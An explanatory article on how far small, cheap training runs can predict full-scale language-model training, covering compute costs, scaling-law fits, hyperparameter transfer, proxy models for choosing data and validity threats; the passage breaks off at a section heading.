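# Developing and Testing Parts of a General AI on Small Hardware Before Full-Scale Training

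## What does it mean to develop part of a general AI cheaply?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems train each one in a very large run, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. They can rarely afford to repeat it, so they first test their choices on smaller models, drop the choices that fail and use the rest in larger models. How much they can learn from these tests matters to anyone with a training budget. It also affects whether people with little hardware could do much of the work towards general AI, which researchers disagree about.

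General AI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, including work its developers did not prepare it for. Some people prefer an economic test, which a system passes once it does most paid work at least as well as people do. Others judge a system by how fast it learns an unfamiliar skill, so mastery of every existing profession would not be enough for them. Today's strongest models arguably pass some versions of the economic test and fail some versions of the learning test. The choice of definition also affects which parts developers would have to build. For example, the ability to learn quickly from a few examples is nearly all that the learning test requires, but it is only a convenience under the economic test.

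### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its training text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A large model goes through trillions of tokens. Its developers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, in advance, and training does not change them. Examples are the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) and the number of layers in the model.

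Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each token in a text it has not trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%, which looks like a modest gain for such a difference in ability.

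Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn this way. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends pretraining loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

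### Three meanings of "component"

People who talk about developing one component of an AI system on its own can have quite different things in mind.

The part may be a training ingredient, such as the optimizer. A researcher trains two small models that differ only in their optimizer and compares their losses, or works out how much more computation the old optimizer needs to match the new one. The researcher then discards the small models and, if the new optimizer did better, uses it in the full-scale run. This assumes that the optimizer will still work well with ten thousand times the computation.

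A "part" of a general AI may mean an ability, such as recalling a fact after seeing it once. To test this, a researcher can give a model an invented name and number, follow them with a few pages of unrelated text, and then ask for the number. Recalling a fact seen once covers two abilities, because the fact may have appeared earlier in the text the model is processing or once among trillions of training tokens. A small model can show that a given design is capable of such recall, but it doesn't produce a component that can be installed in another model. A larger model has to learn the ability again in its own training.

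Or they may mean a module. Some designs for general AI divide the system in advance into modules with defined connections between them, such as a memory that stores and returns records and a planner that works out sequences of actions. A team can build and test the memory, then use that same memory in the finished system. The risk is in how the modules work together. A memory that passed its tests on tidy queries may do badly with the queries a real planner sends.

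Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. If small runs turned out to predict very well which optimizer will do best in a large one, that would show that training recipes can be developed at small scale. It would not show whether anyone can develop planning apart from language, because each small run trained a whole model. Similarly, a memory module that works with many different language models shows that a separate component can perform one function, but it doesn't help anyone choose the learning rate for a full-scale run.

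The range of skills in today's leading systems is also weaker evidence for the modular picture than it may seem. According to Pachocki, developers usually train one predictor on a very large body of text, then draw out particular abilities by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. He says nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. If that is right, a developer can spend years improving what goes into training without ever working directly on an ability.

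Pretraining loss, the usual measure for ingredients, is also not a reliable measure of abilities. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can raise ability a great deal without changing pretraining loss. A small experiment that tracked only the loss could not have detected the gain.

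### What a training run costs

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication. A serviceable estimate needs only two quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. The rule leaves out some work, notably comparing tokens with one another across a long text. It suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these the rule counts only the active ones.

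The table below applies the rule at 20 tokens per parameter, a common reference point from research on scaling laws (formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computation). It assumes a single Nvidia H800 chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, doing useful work at 30% of that peak (its utilisation). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same peak speed for most models, a utilisation between 15% and 35% for pretraining, and a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. The last column of the table assumes $2 an hour.

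| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one chip | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 40 seconds | 2 cents |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.7 days | $225 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 12,800 years | $225 million |

Because the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model with a thousand times the parameters takes a million times the computation. The times in the table are rough and assume 30% utilisation. A 10-million-parameter model rarely comes close to that on a large chip, so its run may well take several minutes instead of 40 seconds. At 15% utilisation, every time in the table doubles. Chips newer than the H800 are a few times faster, which shortens every time by the same factor. A developer would need 100,000 H800s to finish the trillion-parameter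 run in about 47 days.

The run in that row is slightly larger than a typical leading run, at least at one company. Kaplan disclosed, as IT之家 also reported, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Real runs also depart from 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 37 billion active parameters, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 24 times what the rule gives at that ratio. Developers have a reason to exceed the ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run for customers.

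An experiment can be cheap relative to the full-scale run or cheap in absolute terms. One that uses 1% of the computation of the trillion-parameter run trains a 100-billion-parameter model, takes 128 years of one chip's time and costs over $2 million in rent. A company about to spend a hundred times as much may consider that cheap insurance, but few university groups could pay for it even once. Eight H800s, which a well-funded academic group might have, perform about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP in a year, or 0.06% of the trillion-parameter run. That is enough to train one 25-billion-parameter model at the same ratio, or about 600 models of 1 billion parameters.

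The cost of developing a part depends on the number of experiments as well as their size. A search through a thousand combinations of hyperparameters costs about $225,000 with 1-billion-parameter models and about $20 with 10-million-parameter ones. So a finding that developers can settle some choice at 1% of the final cost is useful to a large company but little help to somebody with a single machine, who needs the finding to hold at a millionth of the final cost or less.

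### How much companies spend before the full-scale run

Spending figures give some support to the idea that companies settle a great deal before the final training run. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they estimate 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, over twelve months that ended in 2025.

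The totals for the Chinese companies come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The cost of the final runs, which here include post-training, took more guesswork. Denain and Wu listed the models each company had released, shifting the window by one quarter because the spending comes before the release. They took each model's training FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little. They divided the FLOP by the chip's speed at the assumed utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by the assumed rental price to get dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values to see how much the result changed. The OpenAI share is based on an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million went to final runs.

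The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's total includes computing services bought from others but omits its own hardware, so its true share may be below 12.3%. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the spending at all three companies.

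Denain and Wu point out that spending and FLOP are different quantities. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs crash, researchers stop to find bugs and machines stand idle between runs. The company still pays for those hours. If OpenAI's other research work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs (a made-up figure for illustration), then the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17.5% of the FLOP.

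The remaining 77% to 90% covers more than small experiments. It includes basic research, the generation of synthetic data (text that existing models write for new ones to train on), and the training of models that the company never releases, some of which may have been large. The experiments themselves also vary in size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* states that most computing spending at AI companies goes to experiments, which is more than these figures show. It argues that testing whether an algorithm works at larger scale takes a lot of computation. That may well be true, and if so, much of the spending on experiments may go to ones that a small group could not copy.

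Newer figures for Anthropic lack the split that matters most here. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, put the company's research computing at $4.1 billion in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

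None of these sources gives a share for Anthropic's final runs, but Kaplan's disclosure allows a rough calculation. At Denain and Wu's rental prices and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $140 million and $280 million, which is 2% to 5% of that $5.93 billion. Anthropic trained several models for release in 2026 and pays its own prices for a mix of chips, so the share for all its final runs could be much higher.

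## How well does a small experiment predict a large training run?

Developers use small runs to forecast the loss of a full-scale run and to choose between options, such as two optimizers. Choosing is easier, because forecasts that are wrong by the same amount for both options still rank them correctly. Carefully tuned small models can work well for both purposes when the full-scale run uses up to perhaps a thousand times more computation. There is much less evidence for the increases of a millionfold or more that somebody with a few chips would need. Small runs are also less reliable for choosing training data than for choosing a model design.

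### Fitting a scaling law

To forecast a loss, a researcher first trains a ladder of small models, each perhaps twice the size of the last. At each size the researcher tries many combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the lowest loss, because the formula is meant to describe well-tuned models. A computer then searches for the constants that bring this formula closest to the recorded losses:

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

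Here p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The constant ε (epsilon) is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can be certain of the next word in every text. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. Zeta (ζ) sets how large this term is, and iota (ι) sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. If ι is 0.3, doubling the parameters cuts this term by about 19%. Eta (η) and kappa (κ) do the same for the extra loss from limited data.

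The researcher next checks the formula on a run larger than any used to fit it. If the prediction is close, the researcher enters the p and d of the planned full-scale run to get the forecast.

The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. Training takes about 6pd FLOP, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when adding 1% to the parameters lowers the first term by as much as losing 1% of the tokens raises the second, which means ι × ζ/p^ι = κ × η/d^κ. If c is the total computation, the best p grows as c^(κ/(ι+κ)), the best d grows as c^(ι/(ι+κ)), and the loss above ε falls as c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)). If ι and κ are both 0.3, parameters and tokens should each grow as the square root of computation, and a hundredfold increase in computation halves the loss above ε.

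A ladder needs to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as model size. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then d is always 20p, both terms depend on p alone, and the fit can hardly separate the effect of too few parameters from the effect of too little data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when researchers used such a fit to predict losses at other ratios, the formula above had an average R² of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. This matters because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

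### How two groups got different answers

The first influential scaling laws differed on how much larger a model should be when more computation is available. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as computation to the power of 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. With a hundred times the computation, an exponent of 0.88 means training a model 58 times as large on 1.7 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.5 means training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

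The earlier estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Hoffmann's group then trained a model called Chinchilla by their own rule, and it outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of computation. Developers had therefore used computation inefficiently in some of the largest training runs of the time because of a mistaken reading of small experiments.

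Porian and colleagues found the cause by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the method step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. The table shows the estimated exponent after each step.

| Change to the method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's method) | 0.864 | 0.835 |
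| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal values into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understates the size of the larger models in the study by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Kaplan's group also gave every model the same long warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The smallest models reached their best stopping point before warm-up ended. The group fixed the batch size at about 524,000 tokens, so the small models were adjusted only a few hundred times each. Correcting the way the learning rate falls later in training, which Hoffmann's group had blamed, changed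 the exponent very little.

All three faults affected the smallest training runs most. If the losses from those runs are too high, the fitted line is too steep, and its error grows the further it is extended beyond the data.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar explanation, mainly by calculation and simulation. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was true and simulated 20 models with it, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They then counted parameters as Kaplan's group had, leaving out the embedding table that converts tokens into numbers, and obtained an exponent close to 0.73. Kaplan's group could therefore have got their answer even if Hoffmann's formula is true.

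Hoffmann's result has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the parameter counts in four ways and found that the main conclusions held despite sizable changes. Additive and systematic errors affected the conclusions most. Leaving out of the count a layer that holds most of a small model's parameters but only a small share of a large model's looks like an error of that kind.

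### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

A scaling law for loss does not give the best learning rate for the large model, and copying the small model's rate often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 values per layer. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network either gave very poor results in the widest or made training fail.

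A learning rate tuned on a narrow model can be too large for a wide one. Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, and the optimizer's changes to the weights tend to push that sum in the same direction. At the same learning rate, a single adjustment can therefore move the output about 32 times as far in a layer 32 times as wide. Maximal update parametrization (μP) corrects for this. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, it makes the learning rate for the weights between inner layers proportional to 1/width and rescales the starting weights of the output layer. One adjustment then moves each layer's output the same distance at any width, so a researcher can tune a single master learning rate on a narrow model and use it in a wide one.

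Yang and colleagues list the learning rate, its schedule, momentum and the size of the starting weights among the settings that transfer. They exclude regularization, such as dropout and weight decay, which developers use to stop a model fitting its training data too closely. Their theory covers changes in width, but they support transfer across depth, batch size and length of training only with experiments on transformers, the usual design for language models. In their largest test, they tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, which is practical for a company but not for someone with a single machine.

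Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple later extended the method in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). They showed that μP alone does not carry a learning rate across different batch sizes or lengths of training, and added rules that do. For example, the learning rate should grow in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens, then used its settings without further tuning in a run with about 600 times the computation.

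They also tried giving each type of module inside the network its own settings. In the small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to catch up. In the large run they needed only 1.32 times as much, so the per-module settings transferred but most of their gain was lost. Even the large run used only roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6pd rule, or about one 350,000th of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

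Researchers still disagree about why transfer works, so it is hard to predict how far it will hold as models grow. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, keeps the adjustments similar across widths. On their account, μP acts mostly as an extra warm-up, and a modified warm-up schedule can largely replace it. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that in image models μP transferred well to wider networks but left a much deeper one undertrained.

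### How small can the models be?

Several researchers had concluded that scaling laws become unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the models in those studies were badly tuned, and that the laws hold down to 4 million parameters. A model that small trains in under an hour on one chip, so if they are right, universities could do much of this research.

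The group, from Meta and New York University, trained language models of seven sizes, doubling from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on a single collection of educational web pages. At each size they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They tried between 826 and 934 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest. They fitted the formula to the models of the four smallest sizes, validated their method on the next two sizes, and kept the largest for the final test.

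Lourie and colleagues then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer combinations. With 4 per size, no law was visible. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, because too many of the points came from poor settings. A clear law appeared with 64 but predicted the larger models only roughly. They needed 256 combinations per size to get an accurate one. With the full search, the mean squared error at 268 million parameters was 0.00002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. (Bits per character is the same loss, counted per character of text and with logarithms to base 2.)

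Other refinements made the law more precise, but it was recognisable without them. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the final test by 98%, and choosing settings separately for each amount of data halved it. Six different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Porian and colleagues found that the counting method mattered a good deal, but they were estimating the best model size, not forecasting loss. Loss barely changes near the best size, so an error in the estimated size may have little effect on the forecast.

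Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% of the time with the larger one. A researcher who gives every size the same few tries will record losses that are too high mainly for the small models, which tilts the fitted line in much the same way as the faults in Kaplan's method did.

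Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of hyperparameters affect the loss. This effective number fell towards one as the models grew. If M is the number of random tries and γ is the effective number, the expected gap between the best result found and the best possible one shrinks as M^(−2/γ), ignoring random variation between runs. By their calculation, a search that needs 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters needs about 14 with one and 858 with three. The fall in the effective number may partly explain why so many recipes for transferring settings work tolerably well, since a slightly wrong learning rate does little harm in a large model and the thorough search has to be done on the small one.

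Researchers can test small models thoroughly because the computation needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 1 billion parameters is about 8 times as large as one with 134 million, so training it once takes about as much computation as 64 of the smaller runs. It is about 256 times as large as a model with 4 million parameters, so training it once takes as much computation as about 65,000 of those runs. Lourie and colleagues could train hundreds of 4-million-parameter models with less than 2% of the computation needed for a single 1-billion-parameter run.

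### Where should the normalization layers go?

Lourie and colleagues wanted to show that small experiments can settle a real question, so they chose one that had taken the field nearly three years to resolve. A transformer contains normalization layers, which keep its internal values within a steady range. The 2017 design placed them after the point where each block adds its output to the running total (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved them in front of each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. A theoretical analysis in 2020 largely settled the matter in favour of pre-norm. Its advantage is greatest in deep models, which are expensive to test.

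Lourie and colleagues trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 combinations of settings at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511 combinations at the smallest size, 512 at the middle one and 128 at the largest. The pre-norm runs together used about 2.1 times the compute of a single run at one billion parameters, and the post-norm runs used about 2.5 times. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the whole experiment would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000, depending on how one counts the extra training at the end of each run. The actual cost would be higher because very small models leave much of a large chip idle.

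Before comparing the designs, they ran four checks. First, they used the spread of the best losses to judge whether the search had got close to the best settings. It clearly had for pre-norm, but for post-norm the expected pattern appeared only among the very best runs. Second, they checked whether good settings became more common as the models grew. Good settings became much more common for pre-norm but only slightly more common for post-norm, where many runs still ended up at the same poor loss. Third, they compared loss with scores on several question-answering tests and found that models with equal loss scored about equally, whichever design they used. Finally, they fitted a scaling law to the two smaller model sizes and tested it at 134 million parameters, where it worked very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

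Pre-norm did better across the range tested, which matches what developers now do. Beyond that range, the prediction depended on how the scaling laws were fitted. With a separate ε for each design, the laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at sizes far beyond any trained, but with a shared ε they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead.

They preferred pre-norm because it did better near the data, was easier to tune, and stayed ahead if both designs end at the same loss. These reasons are sensible, and one could add that ε partly reflects how unpredictable the text is, which doesn't depend on where the normalization layers go. But they knew the right answer before they began. Someone running the same experiment in 2018 would have had to use judgement to choose between two fits that gave opposite predictions.

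### Why long extrapolations go wrong

The two fits conflict because they estimate the irreducible error, ε, differently. In small models the terms for limited parameters and limited data are still large, so a fit with a lower ε and a slower decline in those terms can match the measurements almost equally well. In a very large run those terms are close to zero, so the forecast is almost entirely ε.

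The table below compares two invented laws for loss as a function of computation c. Law A is 0.80 + 0.60/c^0.15, and law B is 0.70 + 0.70/c^0.122. Suppose a researcher has measurements from c = 1 to c = 64, roughly the range from a 4-million-parameter model to a 34-million-parameter model.

| Computation (smallest run = 1) | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
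| 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 30 billion | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Within the measured range, the two laws differ by at most about 0.004, which is no more than Lourie and colleagues' typical error at 268 million parameters. At 30 billion times the computation, roughly the gap between their smallest model and a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the laws differ by 0.08. If these were forecasts for two competing designs, noise in the measurements could easily determine which design seemed better. Similarly, when Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data, but their values of ε varied widely.

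Forecast errors grow with distance even when the researcher knows ε exactly. The rest of the formula is then close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so textbook statistics can be used to calculate how much each measurement affects the forecast. If the researcher measures four sizes, each double the last, an error at the largest size shifts a forecast one doubling ahead by the same amount. It shifts a forecast fifteen doublings ahead, about the distance from 34 million parameters to 1 trillion, by 5.2 times as much. An error at the smallest size shifts that forecast almost as far in the opposite direction.

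Researchers should therefore compare designs mainly at sizes they have measured, and should space those sizes widely. Lourie and colleagues also calculate that most of the runs should go to the smallest models but most of the computation to the largest, which are closest in size to the target model. They have not yet tried this plan. None of this helps if one design improves faster with scale than another and overtakes it at a size far larger than any measured. The next section covers that possibility.

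### When does loss stand in for ability?

The results so far concern loss, but a developer cares about what the finished model can do. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how the two are related, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, then changed one feature of the training at a time to see whether the points moved to a different curve.

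Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, moved it a little. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text quite differently, had only a slight effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests, even if their architectures differ a good deal.

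This rule lets Lourie and colleagues judge normalization layers by loss alone. They do not need to know which abilities a given loss will bring, because a design that reaches every loss with less compute will also reach those abilities with less compute. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which can improve smoothly while a model still answers no better than chance, as Mamba did on one set of science questions. Benchmark scores can be much less regular, as a later section describes. The rule also covers only pretraining, since reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

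When models are trained on different data, equal loss no longer means equal ability. A model trained mostly on computer code and one trained mostly on news could have the same average loss on a mixed sample of text but be good at different things. Lourie and colleagues therefore restrict their method to research on the model, not the data. This is a serious restriction because the choice of data is one of the most important decisions a developer makes.

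### Choosing training data with small models

Developers use small models to choose training data. They train a proxy model, a small stand-in for the large one, on each candidate collection of text and pick the collection whose proxy does best. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often this method picks the right collection. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each. They ranked the collections by the average score of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests, and checked how well the smaller models predicted that ranking.

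A single set of models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 possible pairs among 25 collections in the right order, using roughly 2% of the computation that the large models took. Guessing would get 50%. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computation. This is a little surprising, because ranking at a single size cannot predict that one collection will overtake another. They often saw the trends cross, though it was hard to tell a real crossing from random variation.

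How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the test. Models with a hundred-thousandth of the computation could predict it on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but almost no model smaller than the full-sized one could predict it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Predictions also improved on some tests when small models were scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by whether they got it right. With this measure, they correctly predicted about 80% of comparisons on two programming tests that they were too weak to pass, but it did not help on two mathematics tests.

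Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that experiments of this kind have a basic flaw. Researchers usually train the proxy models on every collection with identical hyperparameters to make the comparison fair, as Magnusson and colleagues did at each size. In a company, however, one team chooses the data and another then tunes the hyperparameters to suit it. The collection that does best with one fixed learning rate may not do best after tuning.

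Wang and colleagues show that a very small change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. They trained a 125-million-parameter model separately on DCLM, a well-known collection of web text, and on a version with more of the repetition removed. The original gave lower loss and better benchmark results at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one.

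The main experiment used 23 data collections that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters and came from three model families. The target models had up to 1 billion parameters and were tuned separately for each collection. Altogether this took more than 20,000 runs. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies' ordering of the collections and the tuned models' ordering was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Choosing from the proxies' short list could lead to a collection whose tuned loss was more than 0.25 higher than that of the best collection.

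Their remedy is to train the proxy with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, ten to a hundred times lower than usual. Once the rate fell below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families. This might work because of how a single adjustment with learning rate r changes the test loss. One part of the change is proportional to r and depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text in its effect on the model. The other part is proportional to r² and depends on the curvature of the loss. This second part can reverse the order of two collections, but it becomes negligible when r is tiny. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer is trained.

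The proxy trained this way is a poor model, but it only needs to rank the data correctly. Training one 125-million-parameter model on each of 23 collections, at 20 tokens per parameter, would cost about $80 in hardware rental. Tuning properly, with 256 combinations of settings for each collection, would take 5,888 runs and cost about $20,000.

Magnusson and colleagues counted correctly ordered pairs, while Wang and colleagues calculated rank correlations, so comparing their figures requires converting one measure to the other. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.75 means about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.92 means about 88%. So the two studies probably found similar accuracy with ordinary learning rates, and the low learning rate removed perhaps half of the mistakes. The comparison is loose because the collections and tests differed.

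The remedy may not work as well for much larger models. If a tiny learning rate mainly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text, it may undervalue material that helps only after long training or teaches something the test text doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues found better rankings on nearly all the benchmarks they tried, but their largest target models had only 1 billion parameters. They also never repeated text in training, though developers short of good data may have to.

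### What small runs cannot show about themselves

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences that help to sort out these problems. Statistical validity means that the estimate is reliable despite the limited number of noisy runs. Internal validity means that the change under study caused the difference. External validity means that the effect also holds in the case the researcher cares about, such as the full-scale run. Construct validity means that the quantities in the experiment match the ones in the question.

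The normalization experiment's estimates are fairly reliable because it tested hundreds of combinations of settings. The two designs used the same data and search procedure, so the position of the normalization layers is the likely cause of the difference between them. Construct validity depends on whether loss is a good measure of ability. That is a reasonable assumption when the data is fixed, and the researchers partly checked it with benchmarks. The main weakness of the data experiments was the fixed learning rate. More runs at that rate would have made the rankings more precise but would not have made them correct for tuned models.

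König and colleagues point out that no number of small runs can establish external validity, because the question is whether larger runs behave the same way. Testing a scaling law on a larger model left out of the fit supports the law only up to that model's size. Lourie and colleagues found that a law fitted at 34 million parameters still held at 268 million, with about 64 times the computation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use seven million times as much computation as that larger model. König and colleagues suggest reading the statement that a scaling law exists as a claim that the pattern will continue, which the small runs do not prove.

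Small experiments sometimes predict the results of much larger runs. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, according to König and colleagues. Forecasts of pretraining loss have generally been accurate when the training recipe stayed the same, but much less accurate when it changed. Several groups have had to fit new scaling laws after altering their mix of data. Abilities that appear only above a certain model size cannot be measured in small models.

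Only larger runs can provide the missing evidence. A company that trains a new flagship model every few months gets some of it along the way, because each finished model shows how far off the last forecast was. A group with eight chips has to rely on what others publish, and most companies publish little about their recipes. König and colleagues mention the Marin project, which openly documents its training recipes, as one source.

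## Which improvements show their worth, or their faults, only at large scale?

Small runs can reveal most improvements, but they often give a poor idea of how large the gain will be, and they can miss faults. Some changes, such as the switch to transformers, bring a modest gain in small runs that grows with the size of the run. A developer with little hardware can handle these fairly easily, because noticing the gain is enough. Other changes help only above a certain size and do nothing, or even do harm, below it, so finding their benefit takes runs at several sizes. A change can also pass every small test and then break a larger run, and finding that kind of fault usually takes a large run.

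### Measuring a gain in computation

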